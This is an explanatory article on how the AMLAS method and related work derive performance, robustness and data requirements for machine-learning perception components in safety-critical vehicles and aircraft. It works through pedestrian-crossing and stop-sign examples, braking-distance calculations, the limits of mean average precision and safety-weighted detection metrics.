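# Deriving performance, robustness and data requirements for machine-learning components in safety-related systems

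## Safety requirements, learned components and the AMLAS method

A safety-related system is one whose failure can hurt people, such as a car, an aircraft or a program that helps doctors read scans. Its engineers write safety requirements, which state what the system must do or avoid to keep risk acceptable, and then gather evidence that the system meets them. Machine learning (ML) makes both tasks harder. A neural network that detects pedestrians learns from thousands of example images rather than following steps that someone has written down. Engineers have to turn a requirement such as "stop if a pedestrian is crossing" into requirements for the network that specify how often it may miss a pedestrian, in which light and weather that limit must hold, and what images its developers need to build and test it.

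The best-known method for this translation is AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), at the University of York, set it out in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. It builds on older safety engineering but departs from it when a requirement is allocated to the learned component.

### From hazard to requirement

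Safety engineering starts from hazards, which are system states that can lead to harm. For a self-driving car, one hazard is entering a crossing while a pedestrian is on it. Engineers judge how likely and how severe the harm would be, decide what level of risk is acceptable, and write a system safety requirement that keeps the risk below that level. They then divide the requirement among the parts of the car. The brakes must stop the car within a certain distance, and the detection software must report the pedestrian while the car is still at least that far from the crossing.

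*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026), the companion to AMLAS for whole systems, lists what any process for deriving safety requirements needs. Engineers identify safety requirements at each level of design decomposition. Each requirement preserves the intent of the one above it and is traceable to it. Engineers assign each requirement to a component and test at each level of integration for evidence that the component meets it. They also look for single causes that could make several parts fail at once. The list draws on established practice, particularly ARP4754A, a recommended practice for developing civil aircraft.

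With ordinary software, the chain of requirements extends down to the code. Suppose the brake controller is required to command full brake pressure within 50 milliseconds of a stop request. A programmer writes code to do this, a reviewer checks the code against the requirement, and a tester sends stop requests and times the response. If a test fails, someone can find and correct the faulty line.

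A learned component has no lines of code that engineers can check against a requirement. *The Safety of Autonomy*, by McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, argues that existing safety processes still apply to autonomous systems but must be supplemented, especially where machine learning handles perception and decisions. Engineers can still analyse hazards and allocate requirements to components, but they lack the last step, which is to turn a component's written requirement into something they can check in a trained network.

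### Supervised learning

Most learned components in autonomous systems come from supervised learning. Developers collect inputs, for example photographs of streets, and people attach a label to each one giving the right answer, for example "pedestrian" with a box drawn around the person. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, give the standard formulation. The training set is a list of *n* pairs,

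T = (x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂), … , (xₙ, yₙ),

where each x is an input and each y its label. Behind the pairs they assume an unknown function f that produces the right label for any input, so that y = f(x). Learning means finding another function, h, that approximates f.

For an image, x is a long list of pixel values. A single frame of high-definition video has 1,920 × 1,080 pixels with three colour values each, or 6,220,800 numbers (the paper misprints this as 6,229,800), so developers usually shrink or crop the frame before learning starts. The function h contains adjustable numbers called parameters. A training program compares the output of h with the labels, measures the error with a formula called the loss function, changes the parameters slightly to reduce the loss, and repeats this many times. AMLAS mainly addresses off-line learning, in which all training happens before the system goes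 into use.

A small loss on the training set is weak evidence that a model will work on new inputs. A function that stored every training image with its label would make no errors on that set and could still fail on the next photograph. Developers estimate generalisation, the ability to give right answers on inputs not used in training, by holding back some labelled examples and counting errors on those. For a task like finding pedestrians in street scenes, the count practically never reaches zero, so a requirement that allowed no errors would rule out every available model. A usable requirement has to state a tolerable error rate and the conditions in which it applies.

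### Data as part of the specification

Nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of six million pixel values, so labelled images take the place of a definition. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) says that the data "encode the requirements we wish to be embodied in our ML model". It gives the example of a person walking astride a bicycle, who could be labelled a pedestrian or a cyclist. If the labellers choose "cyclist", a model trained on those images will tend to do the same, and the labellers will have decided a safety question that the requirements documents may not mention.

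Hawkins and colleagues see a danger in leaving the specification loose, although developers like it because it lets them tackle tasks that nobody can specify in full. Safety incidents are rare, so a data set collected from normal driving holds few examples of them, yet developers still have to show that the system controls the risk in exactly those cases. For that they need concrete requirements, written separately from the data. They also need such requirements to judge whether the data are adequate. If the data were the whole specification, any model that agreed with them would be correct by definition, and nobody could object that the data contained no night scenes, because that objection depends on a written requirement that the car should work at night.

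### Counting errors

An invented example illustrates the terms used in such requirements. Developers test a pedestrian detector on 1,000 images kept out of training, 100 of which contain a pedestrian. The detector reports a pedestrian in 110 images and is right in 95 of them. It therefore misses the pedestrian in five images (false negatives) and reports one in 15 images that have none (false positives). It correctly reports nothing in the other 885.

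Recall is the share of real pedestrians that the detector finds, here 95 out of 100, or 95%. Precision is the share of its reports that are right, here 95 out of 110, or about 86%. Developers can usually trade one against the other, because most detectors give each possible object a score and report only those above a threshold. A lower threshold gives fewer misses and more false alarms. The two errors also cause different harm, since a car that misses a pedestrian may hit them, while a car that brakes for a pedestrian who isn't there may be hit from behind.

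Both percentages depend on which images were in the test. A system's operational design domain (ODD) is the stated set of conditions engineers design it for, such as town streets in daylight or dusk, at speeds up to 50 km/h and with no snow. If the developers took all 1,000 images around midday, a recall of 95% is not evidence of the recall at dusk.

Whether 95% is enough depends on the rest of the car. A camera delivers many frames as the car approaches a crossing, so one missed frame may do no harm. This reasoning belongs in the safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. Here, the safety case would have the claim that the car is safe at crossings at the top and the test results at the bottom. The levels between would explain why the results support the claim and state the assumptions behind that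 reasoning. AMLAS supplies argument patterns, which are templates for such arguments with blanks for the details of a particular system.

### Model and component

The ML model is the trained mathematical function alone, h in the notation above. The ML component is the model together with the hardware and software it runs on, including any processing before and after the model. A requirement that the detector respond within a tenth of a second applies to the component, because the response time depends on the processor. Hawkins and colleagues note that engineers cannot fully test such a requirement on the model alone.

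The model can also change when developers integrate it into the component. Paterson and colleagues describe a detector that developers build with TensorFlow, an ML library, and then convert to TensorFlow Lite, a version for small devices. The conversion stores the model's parameters at lower precision, which may reduce its performance. The developers have to repeat the verification on the hardware that will go into the vehicle.

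### The six stages of AMLAS

Developers apply AMLAS alongside the development of the component. In the 2021 guidance, they end each stage by filling in one argument pattern, so the safety case grows as they go. Each stage has the following inputs and outputs.

| Stage | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | System safety requirements; descriptions of the system, its environment and the ML component | Safety requirements allocated to the component |
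| 2. ML safety requirements | Allocated safety requirements | ML safety requirements; results of checking that they are the right ones |
| 3. Data management | ML safety requirements | Data requirements and their justification; three data sets; a log of how the team produced them; results of checking them |
| 4. Model learning | ML safety requirements; development and internal test data | The model; a log of design decisions; internal test results |
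| 5. Model verification | ML safety requirements; verification data; the model | Verification results and log |
| 6. Model deployment | System safety requirements; descriptions of the system and environment; the model; operating scenarios | Log of predicted erroneous behaviour; results of integration tests |

In the scoping stage, engineers decide which part of a system safety requirement the learned component must meet. In the guidance's running example, the component must identify pedestrians on or close to a crossing, in their correct position, when the car is 50 metres away. This requirement does not refer to a model, score or data set, and it would apply equally to a component without machine learning. How much the component must achieve depends on the rest of the system. The requirement can be less demanding if there is a backup that does not rely on learning. It can also be less demanding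 if a human checks the output, provided the engineers allow for automation bias, the tendency of people to trust what a machine tells them.

The AMLAS argument starts from this allocation and explicitly assumes that the system's safety process has identified the right requirements. The safety case for the whole system has to justify that assumption. A hazard that the safety process misses may therefore remain undetected. As a partial safeguard, Hawkins and colleagues ask engineers to analyse the model's outputs for new failure modes and report any they find back to the system level.

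In Stage 2, developers turn the allocated requirement into ML safety requirements, which are stated in terms they can measure on the model. These must always include performance requirements, which limit how often or how far the model may be wrong, and robustness requirements, which state the range of conditions over which that performance must hold. For the crossing, the guidance gives the examples of identifying whether a person is present with an accuracy of at least 0.93 and locating the person to within five pixels of their true position. Both must hold across the expected range of lighting and for any pose. The guidance does not show how to derive either figure from the risk of hitting a pedestrian. Developers then check that the ML safety requirements meet the intent of the allocated requirement, usually through expert review or by simulating a system that satisfies the ML safety requirements.

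Stage 3 derives data requirements, which cover relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. For instance, a robustness requirement about lighting leads to a requirement for images from all times of day. Suitable data make it possible to train a model that meets its safety requirements, but Hawkins and colleagues state that data alone cannot guarantee this. Testing can show that a model misses a performance threshold, whereas the claim that a set of data requirements is sufficient rests on expert review and statistical analysis, which leaves more room for judgement.

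The same stage produces three data sets. Developers use the development data to build the model and the internal test data to compare candidate models and choose one. The people who gather the verification data look for realistic ways to make the model fail. These data stay hidden from the developers until they consider a model fit for release, because developers who knew the difficult images could train a model to handle only those images without fixing the general weakness behind them.

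Stages 4 to 6 cover training, independent verification and deployment in the real system. Developers may have to return to an earlier stage from any of them. If internal tests show that the model fails more often in bright sunlight, the developers may return to stage 3 and collect more sunlit images. If verification reveals conditions that nobody had considered, they may have to change the requirements.

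### Origins and editions

AMLAS started from the survey by Ashmore and colleagues. The survey divided the lifecycle of an ML component into data management, model learning, model verification and model deployment, and described the properties each stage's output should have, including the four properties of data. AMLAS added two stages before these, scoping and ML safety requirements, which linked the model's development to the system's hazards.

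Paterson first presented the process at a workshop in New York in February 2020, according to the University of York's *AAIP launches new guidance to assure the safety of machine learned components* (2021). AAIP is the Assuring Autonomy International Programme, the research programme behind the work. Version 1 of the guidance came out in February 2021. SACE followed in July 2022, with eight stages that lead to a safety case for a whole autonomous system. Hawkins explains in Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Assuring Autonomy International Programme launch new guidance* that the AMLAS safety case fits inside this larger one. Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues revised SACE in July 2026, mainly its verification stage.

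AMLAS seems to have had no second edition. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* page listed none in August 2026, and it gives the launch year as 2022 instead of 2021. The closest thing to an update is the journal article by Paterson and colleagues, which keeps the six stages but reworks the last one, deployment. In the 2021 version, that stage had three activities, beginning with integrating the model. The article has four: developers record the assumptions they made about the target system, check the actual platform against them, test the integration and complete the argument. This raises the number of activities in the whole method from 17 to 18.

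### Declared scope

Hawkins and colleagues limit AMLAS to the ML component and tell readers to use it alongside other safety standards. It mainly covers off-line supervised learning. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) has since extended it to reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error. Paterson and colleagues say they have in mind traditional models, such as image classifiers, and not large language models.

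Acceptable risk targets also come from outside AMLAS, either from experts in the field or from regulation. Given a tolerable collision rate from one of these sources, AMLAS can help engineers derive a tolerable rate of missed pedestrians.

*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) criticises AMLAS for concentrating on the period before deployment. It acknowledges that AMLAS supports monitoring in use, but finds that the method does not fully address systems that continue to learn or adapt. It also finds few software tools for automating the work, though York has offered a prototype for the diagramming program Microsoft Visio since May 2022. The York team largely agrees about learning in use and plans to extend AMLAS to continuous assurance throughout a system's life. Paterson and colleagues also name open questions more central to the method: how to define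 precise metrics for ML safety requirements (stage 2) and how to justify the desired properties of data on safety grounds (stage 3).

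## From a hazard to a requirement on the component

Scoping, the first stage of AMLAS, derives a requirement on one component from a system safety requirement, which should state how much risk is acceptable. A change in the environment, the system's architecture or the component's role can change the derived requirement. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of ML components that predict deaths among COVID-19 patients in intensive care. The predictions depend heavily on which patients a hospital admits to intensive care, and admission criteria vary with demand and capacity, so a requirement that suits one hospital may not suit another.

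### Where acceptable-risk figures come from

Hawkins and colleagues list three sources of requirements. The first is an existing system, which engineers can require the new one to match or to beat by some margin. The second is a standard that gives a figure. For example, civil aviation guidance sets a maximum probability for each severity of failure (Pai, 2025, *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*). The third source is experts and users, whose views may rest on physics, law and ethics, personal experience or the failures of similar systems.

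The obvious benchmark for a self-driving car is a human driver, and Paterson and colleagues outline how to derive a requirement for stop-sign detection from it. Engineers first estimate how many signs a careful and competent driver would miss in 1,000 miles, then divide by the number of signs over that distance. With invented figures, a driver who misses one sign in 10,000 miles and passes 5,000 signs on the way has a miss rate of 1 in 5,000. A camera captures many frames of each sign, so engineers then use the frame rate and the car's decision rule to calculate how many of those frames the detector must find the sign in. Paterson and colleagues conclude that the detector must find the sign in 95% of frames in which a stop sign is within 80 metres, but they publish none of the figures used to reach that requirement.

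The choice of human benchmark also matters. Accident statistics cover all drivers, including drunk and tired ones, so they understate how safely a careful and competent driver drives.

### The pedestrian crossing

The crossing example in AMLAS comes from *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues, 2020), earlier work by Bosch and the University of York. The paper starts from the requirement that a self-driving car "shall stop at the crossing if a pedestrian is crossing". It allocates part of this requirement to the object detection component, which receives 30 images a second from a camera above the rear-view mirror and draws a box around each pedestrian. The operational design domain is UK roads in daylight and variable weather.

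The example is simplified by assuming that pedestrians cross only at the crossing and that anyone within one metre of it intends to cross. It also leaves out the requirement that the car should not stop needlessly. The component must meet five requirements.

| Label | Requirement on the component | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| RQ1 | When the car is 50 metres from the crossing, identify pedestrians on or close to it in their correct position | A comfortable stop from 60 km/h takes around 50 metres |
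| RQ1.1 | Miss no object in more than 1 of 5 frames | Computing power is limited, and the next component ignores changes that last one frame |
| RQ1.2 | Place pedestrians within 50 cm of their actual position | The authors judge that 50 cm leaves a sufficient safety margin |
| RQ2 | Perform as required in all situations within the operational design domain | Outside it, the car changes to a fail-safe mode or manual driving |
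| RQ3 | Perform as required despite defined component failures | Engineers cannot assume that every part always works perfectly |

Gauerhof and colleagues go on to derive 14 data requirements, RQ4 to RQ17, from these five.

The system requirement does not specify an acceptable level of risk. Read literally, it never allows a failure to stop, while RQ1.1 allows the detector to miss pedestrians in some frames. Without a tolerable rate of failures to stop, nobody can calculate whether a limit of 1 missed frame in 5 is strict enough. Pai similarly criticizes the paper for offering limited explanation of how its metrics and values follow from safety objectives.

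### Checking the 50 metres

Gauerhof and colleagues assume that comfortable braking on a damp road takes roughly 20 km/h off the car's speed every second. From 60 km/h, the car stops in three seconds. Its average speed while braking is 30 km/h, or 8.33 metres per second, so the braking distance is

8.33 m/s × 3 s = 25 m.

This is half the distance in RQ1, and the paper does not explain the other 25 metres. They could represent the distance travelled before the brakes act. At 60 km/h a car covers 16.67 metres per second, so it travels 25 metres in 1.5 seconds. Brake's *New figures show Highway Code falls short on stopping distances* gives 1.5 seconds as the average time a driver needs to perceive a hazard and react, which the charity obtained from the Transport Research Laboratory. A table of the same figures from the driver-safety company eDriving puts the total stopping distance from 40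 mph (64 km/h) at 51 metres. A self-driving car also needs time to process images, decide and apply the brakes.

The extra distance could also be a margin for roads more slippery than damp ones, since a car that slowed by only 10 km/h each second would need 50 metres to stop. Or it could be a mistake, because multiplying the full speed of 16.67 metres per second by three seconds gives 50 metres but ignores that the car is slowing down.

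The explanation matters to anyone who later changes the car. If the 25 metres allow for processing time, a slower computer will use up some of that distance. If they allow for slippery roads, none of it is left for processing. If they are a mistake and processing is quick, the requirement may be nearly twice as demanding as it needs to be, and detection gets harder with distance. A pedestrian who is 120 pixels tall at 25 metres is about 60 pixels tall at 50 metres. Gauerhof and colleagues trained a detector whose miss rate, averaged over several false-alarm levels, was about 8% for pedestrians in full view who were 100 to 200 pixels tall and 47% for those who were 50 to 75 pixels tall.

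Engineers can avoid the ambiguity by listing each part of the distance separately:

detection distance = v × (t₁ + t₂) + v² / 2a.

Here v is the speed, t₁ the time the system needs to recognise the object, t₂ the time from recognition to braking, and a the deceleration. Pai gives such figures for a system that warns pilots when their aircraft taxies towards a No Entry sign. The top speed is 30 knots (15.43 m/s), the maximum deceleration 6 m/s², the pilot's reaction time 3 seconds and the detection distance 85 metres. The formula gives 46.3 metres for the pilot's reaction and 19.8 metres for braking, which leaves 18.9 metres, or 1.2 seconds, for recognising the sign. A reviewer who thinks that pilots need four seconds can see from these figures that the system would fail, because the extra second takes up 15.4 of the 18.9 metres.

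### One frame in five, and 50 centimetres

At 60 km/h and 30 images a second, the car moves 56 centimetres between frames, so a single missed frame matters little, and the component that receives the detections ignores it. This justifies tolerating isolated misses, but RQ1.1 does not clearly limit the detector to those. If it allows one miss in any five consecutive frames, at least four good frames separate any two misses. If the limit is an average over the whole approach, the detector could miss a pedestrian in six consecutive frames out of 30 and still comply, although the next component would not ignore a gap of that length. The justification also does not explain the choice of five frames, since a limit of one miss in any three consecutive frames would keep misses apart too.

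The 50-centimetre error that RQ1.2 permits was chosen by judgement, without a calculation. It also affects how the car applies the rule that anyone within one metre of the crossing intends to cross. Suppose a pedestrian stands 80 centimetres from the crossing and the detector places them 50 centimetres too far away. The car then registers a pedestrian at 1.3 metres and drives on, although the detector has met its requirement. To allow for the permitted error, the decision software would have to treat everyone the detector reports within 1.5 metres as intending to cross.

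### Conditions and failures

RQ2 and RQ3 extend the performance requirements to all the conditions the car may meet, but both leave some of these conditions for the rest of the vehicle to handle. Night driving is outside the operational design domain, so RQ2 does not require the detector to cope with it. Another system in the car must then detect nightfall and hand over control safely. For RQ3, engineers analyse how parts can fail and list the failures the detector must tolerate, such as a camera lens that gets scratched with age. The vehicle's safety case must address any failure not on the list.

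The braking figure fits RQ2 poorly. It assumes a damp road, but the operational design domain allows variable weather, and Gauerhof and colleagues do not exclude ice or snow. Paterson and colleagues, in their stop-sign example, ask instead for the car's worst-case braking in adverse road conditions.

Gauerhof and colleagues could not establish whether their trained detector met RQ1.1, RQ2 or RQ3. They lacked the software pipeline for the frame-by-frame check, their videos came from only five locations, and they had no images from worn sensors.

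### How the rest of the system changes the requirement

Processing after the detector can allow a much looser requirement on single frames. Paterson and colleagues allow their detector to report a non-existent stop sign in just under 1% of frames. With a camera that takes 30 images a second, this could mean a false sign about every three seconds. A car couldn't brake for all of them, so the figure is reasonable only if later software discards isolated reports. But the car keeps moving while that software waits for more frames. If the decision software at the crossing needed half a second of consistent detections, the car would travel another eight metres, so the detector would have to start finding pedestrians at 58 metres to support a decision at 50.

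Later processing can also correct a cautious assumption. Gauerhof and colleagues suggest predicting where pedestrians are heading, so that the car does not have to stop for someone near the crossing but walking away from it. Safety at the crossing would then depend on the prediction as well as the detection.

A human supervisor usually lowers the required rigour. In *Runway Sign Classifier*, Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues (2023) compare three uses of a neural network that reads airport signs. In aviation, a design assurance level sets how rigorously a system must be developed, with level A the strictest. If the network only informs pilots, who keep watching the runway themselves, level D is enough. If it triggers cockpit warnings or automatic braking, the system needs level C. Fully autonomous taxiing requires level B or A, depending on the aircraft.

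Pai likewise treats the pilot as the main protection against entering a restricted area and the warning system as an extra one, which is partly why a missing warning counts as a minor failure. But the pilot also makes the distance requirement stricter, because the three seconds of reaction time account for more than half of the 85 metres. If the aircraft braked automatically, the same calculation would give a detection distance of about 39 metres, but the reliability requirement would be stricter because the pilot would no longer be the main protection.

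Redundancy also has mixed effects. Dmitriev and colleagues designed a level C system from two networks that each need only level D. Different people developed the networks, using different architectures, programming languages and simulated images, to make shared mistakes less likely. A monitor compares the outputs and marks the result invalid if the networks disagree.

Suppose each network misses 5% of signs, independently of the other. Both then miss the same sign in only 0.25% of cases, but in another 9.5% only one network finds it and the monitor marks the result invalid. A pilot can respond to an invalid signal by looking out of the window, but a driverless car would have to slow down or brake, and might do so often. The 0.25% is also too low, since thick fog would probably make both networks miss the same signs. Engineers who relax a requirement because of redundancy need evidence that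 the two channels fail for different reasons.

### If the allocated requirement is wrong

AMLAS takes the allocated requirement as correct. One objection is that a faultless safety case for the component could therefore rest on a false premise. In the crossing example, developers might prove that their detector finds pedestrians at 50 metres in all weathers. But if the car actually approached at 80 km/h, it would need about 78 metres to stop, given the assumed braking and 1.5 seconds of delay, and would run through the crossing. Tests of the detector would not reveal this problem.

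Such errors also occur in published work. Pai took the aircraft example from an earlier safety assessment and concluded that the assessment had wrongly treated a missing warning as equivalent to the loss of the warning function. A warning can fail to appear because the network does not recognise the sign, even while the whole system is running normally.

Hawkins and colleagues reply that this is a job for the whole system's safety case. That division of work is sensible, because the people who train a detector are seldom experts on brakes or traffic. SACE, the companion method for whole systems, covers the step. Shahbeigi and Hawkins (2025) explain in *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* that SACE requires engineers to justify that the requirements at each level are sufficient, as well as to record which requirement each one came from.

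The reply assigns responsibility but provides little method. Shahbeigi and Hawkins, both at York, acknowledge that neither SACE nor AMLAS gives detailed guidance on defining ML safety requirements, assessing them or demonstrating their traceability. Paterson and colleagues advise system safety engineers and ML developers to work together on the descriptions of the system and its environment, and suggest adding a separate argument for why each description is good enough. For the crossing, that argument would have to account for the unexplained 25 metres.

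## Choosing what to measure

A component requirement refers to signs, pedestrians and metres, whereas an object detector outputs labelled, scored boxes on an image. Hawkins and colleagues note that developers generally cannot measure risk on a model directly, so they must translate safety into quantities they can calculate from test data. If they choose an unsuitable quantity, meeting even a demanding threshold may not make the car safe.

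The stop-sign example by Paterson and colleagues shows the difficulty. Scoping gives them three requirements on the detection component:

- **SR1:** detect any stop sign on the planned path, in its correct location, in 95% of frames in which the sign is within 80 metres.
- **SR2:** keep the probability of reporting a stop sign where none exists below 1% in each frame.
- **SR3:** place stop signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.

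They then translate all three into a single performance requirement on the model, MLR1: the mean average precision for stop signs must be at least 0.90. Mean average precision is the standard benchmark for object detectors. It is appealing here because it combines recall, precision and accuracy of position, which roughly match SR1, SR2 and SR3.

### How mean average precision works

The calculation starts with intersection over union, which is the area shared by the detector's box and the labelled box, divided by the total area they cover. Suppose a sign fills a box 50 pixels square and the detector draws a box of the same size 10 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 40 × 50 = 2,000 pixels and together cover 2,500 + 2,500 − 2,000 = 3,000, so the intersection over union is 0.67. Benchmarks count a detection as correct if this value reaches a fixed limit, commonly 0.5 or 0.7 (Gamerdinger,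 Teufel and colleagues, 2025, *EPSM*). The shifted box would therefore count as correct with a limit of 0.5 but not with 0.7.

Developers then sort all detections by score, from highest to lowest, and recalculate recall and precision after each one. Here is an invented test with five signs, one of which the detector never finds:

| Detection | Correct? | Recall so far | Precision so far |
|---|---|---|---|
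| 1 | Yes | 0.2 | 1.00 |
| 2 | Yes | 0.4 | 1.00 |
| 3 | No | 0.4 | 0.67 |
| 4 | Yes | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| 5 | Yes | 0.8 | 0.80 |

Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall. In a common version, the precision at each level of recall is the best value the detector achieves at that level or any higher one. This is 1.00 up to a recall of 0.4, then 0.80 up to 0.8, and zero beyond that, so

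average precision = 0.4 × 1.00 + 0.4 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.72.

Mean average precision is the mean of this figure over all classes of object. For stop signs alone, the two are the same.

An older version averages precision at eleven evenly spaced levels of recall, from 0 to 1, and gives 0.75 for the same detections. *Improving the Safety of 3D Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving using IoGT* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) points out that surveys have found more than ten variants of the calculation. MLR1 specifies neither the variant nor the overlap limit, so two teams could test the same detector and disagree about whether it passes.

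### Testing the replacement

Suppose a detector never reports a false sign, finds 90% of real signs and always misses the rest. Its precision is 1.00 up to a recall of 0.9 and zero beyond, so its average precision is 0.90. It meets MLR1 but fails SR1, which requires 95%. If the missed 10% are particular signs, such as faded ones, the car will not detect them however many frames its camera takes.

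Raising the limit to 0.95 would only partly solve the problem. Precision cannot exceed 1, so an average precision of 0.95 implies that recall reaches at least 0.95 at some score threshold. But the car uses a single threshold, while average precision summarises all of them. A detector might find 95% of signs only at a low threshold, where it also reports false signs in 5% of empty frames, and meet the 1% limit only at a higher threshold, where it finds just 85% of signs. No single threshold would then satisfy both SR1 and SR2.

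A detector can also meet the original requirements but fail MLR1. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 test frames contain a stop sign. The detector finds 950 of the signs and falsely reports a sign in 80 of the 9,000 frames without one, or 0.9%. Its precision is 950 out of 1,030, or 0.92. If the false reports have the highest scores, its average precision is 0.95 × 0.92, or about 0.88. With the same error rates but signs in half the frames, average precision would be at least 0.94. Average precision therefore depends on how common signs are in the test data, but the error rates set in SR1 and SR2 do not.

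### What a justification would take

Paterson and colleagues say developers must separately show that a model meeting the 0.90 threshold satisfies SR1, SR2 and SR3, since they do not claim that the threshold is sufficient by itself. For SR3, they propose calculating distances from the video images and showing that an overlap low enough to violate MLR1 also violates the 1.2-metre limit.

That argument would show that MLR1 is no stricter than SR3, but safety depends on the converse. Any detection that misplaces a sign by more than 1.2 metres must fail the overlap test.

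Whether an overlap limit secures SR3 depends on the direction of the error. Assume a sign 75 centimetres wide and an overlap limit of 0.5. A box of the right size reaches that limit when it is 25 centimetres too far to one side, so the overlap test is much stricter than SR3 for sideways errors. But the test can miss large distance errors if the car estimates distance from the size of the box. For a sign 80 metres away, a box with sides 1.5% too short puts the sign 1.2 metres too far away, yet its overlap with the correct box can still be 0.97. A box with sides 29% too short can just pass the 0.5 limit while placing the sign at about 113 metres. None of the usual overlap limits would secure SR3 when distance is estimated this way. Developers would need another source of distance, such as laser measurements or a map, and would have to test the error in metres.

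The other two requirements are easier to check. For SR1, developers count the frames in which the detector finds a sign within 80 metres, using the score threshold that the car will use. For SR2, they run the detector at the same threshold on frames without signs and count the false reports. Once developers have made these counts and measured position in metres, they have tested all three requirements directly, and MLR1 adds little to the safety argument. Paterson and colleagues come close to this approach when they suggest plotting each candidate model's performance on SR1 and SR2 and selecting one with the best trade-off.

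Using several measures also fits the advice in AMLAS, where Hawkins and colleagues warn that relying too much on one measure is likely to produce systems that meet their acceptance criteria but behave in unintended ways. In *Approach to Define the Reliability of Safety-Related Machine Learning Based Functions*, Si, Krini and colleagues propose separate minimums for recall, precision and overlap in pedestrian detection. They would also report results separately for pedestrians 10 to 20 metres away and 30 to 50 metres away, because a car needs about 10 metres to brake from 30 km/h and 29 metres from 50 km/h. However, they treat a detector's average precision of 90.2% as its probability of finding a pedestrian in one frame. This is wrong, because many combinations of recall and precision give the same average precision.

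### Errors of unequal harm

Si and colleagues link recall to pedestrian safety and precision mainly to passengers' comfort. Paterson and colleagues treat falsely detected stop signs as a safety problem too, because needless stops can lead to sudden overtaking and rear-end collisions. The right balance between recall and precision depends on the system. In cancer screening, Hawkins and colleagues would set acceptable rates of true and false positives based on how well human experts perform and how closely clinicians check the output.

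SR2 allows a false stop sign about every three seconds at 30 frames a second and relies on later software to filter out isolated reports. But a rate per frame does not distinguish 18 scattered errors in a minute from 18 consecutive ones caused by an advertising board, and a filter might accept the consecutive errors as a real sign. A requirement could also limit how many false signs persist long enough to pass the filter.

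Long-lasting false objects occur. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) describes one that a detection system reported for 19 seconds, roughly 20 metres ahead of the car.

Accuracy counts all misread signs equally, even though some errors are more dangerous than others. Hawkins and colleagues compare reading a 40 mph sign as 30 with reading it as 70. Suppose two classifiers each misread two in every 100 such signs, one always as 30 and the other always as 70. Both are 98% accurate, but the second classifier's errors could make the car drive 30 mph too fast. Developers can allow fewer readings above the true speed limit than below it.

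Some position errors are also more dangerous than others. Liao and colleagues (2022) require a predicted box to cover the whole object as seen from the car and to be no farther away than the object. Intersection over union doesn't distinguish errors that meet this requirement from errors that violate it. A box 10% too large in both dimensions can score 0.83, and so can one that leaves 17% of a pedestrian uncovered. In the second case, the planner (the software that chooses the car's path and speed) may treat the uncovered part as free space. The requirement isn't enough alone, as Liao and colleagues acknowledge, because a detector could satisfy it by placing every object directly in front of the car, which would then never move. Developers still need an accuracy measure to exclude such a detector.

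### Measures that weight errors by danger

Several research groups have tried to build these differences into the measure itself. The simplest approach gives more weight to whatever is close. Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, modify intersection over union so that the near side of an object counts more. Each point in the labelled box has the weight

(distance to the object's centre ÷ distance to the point)^α,

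where a larger α puts more emphasis on the near side. With α = 2 and an object centred 10 metres away, a point at 8 metres has a weight of 1.56 and a point at 12 metres a weight of 0.69. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) instead restricts average precision to unobstructed objects that matter for planning, and compares the corners of boxes rather than their centres.

A nearby object may be moving away, however, so other measures consider whether a collision is likely. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) takes into account the safe following distance and the type of collision that could result. Gamerdinger and colleagues multiply an object's criticality by the likely severity of a crash. One part of the criticality score depends on the time to collision *t*, in seconds:

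C = 1 / (1 + e^(3(t − 2.5))).

The value is close to 1 at one second, 0.5 at 2.5 seconds and close to 0 at four seconds. The final score gives extra weight to the worst errors, so that many correct detections cannot hide one dangerous miss.

Gamerdinger and colleagues tested their safety score for object detection on 159 simulated scenarios that end in a crash, using a statistical model of a detector. The mean safety score was 0.697, while the mean F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.974. In one scenario, the detector missed a car approaching from the left. The safety score fell from 0.74 to 0.04 as the cars converged, but F1 stayed between 0.76 and 0.93.

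The example shows what F1 can hide, but not how safe a component with a score of 0.697 is. The older *Comprehensive Safety Metric* gave a mean of 0.510 in the same test. On the five-level scale that Gamerdinger and colleagues use, one score is "good" and the other is "bad". A developer who wrote either score into a requirement would still have to relate it to an accident rate.

Kaul and colleagues avoid abstract scores by expressing errors in physical units. For a missed object moving at constant speed, the braking needed to avoid it is

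a = v² / (2(R − vt)),

where v is the closing speed, R the distance and t the reaction time. At a closing speed of 10 m/s and a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, a car that notices the object at 30 metres must brake at 1.9 m/s², which is comfortable. At 15 metres it must brake at 4.2 m/s², which Kaul and colleagues class as critical. For a false object, they multiply the average braking by the duration of the error to estimate how much speed the car would lose. The 19-second false object comes to 7.2 m/s, or 26 km/h.

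They applied these measures to three detection systems on nuScenes, a large collection of recorded drives. The results for cars were:

| System | False objects | Total needless loss of speed (m/s) | Missed objects | Total of peak braking demands (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB3DMOT | 36,239 | 60,242 | 3,252 | 7,550 |
| CenterPoint | 40,172 | 39,955 | 3,554 | 8,247 |
| BEVFusion | 3,440 | 4,723 | 3,865 | 9,766 |

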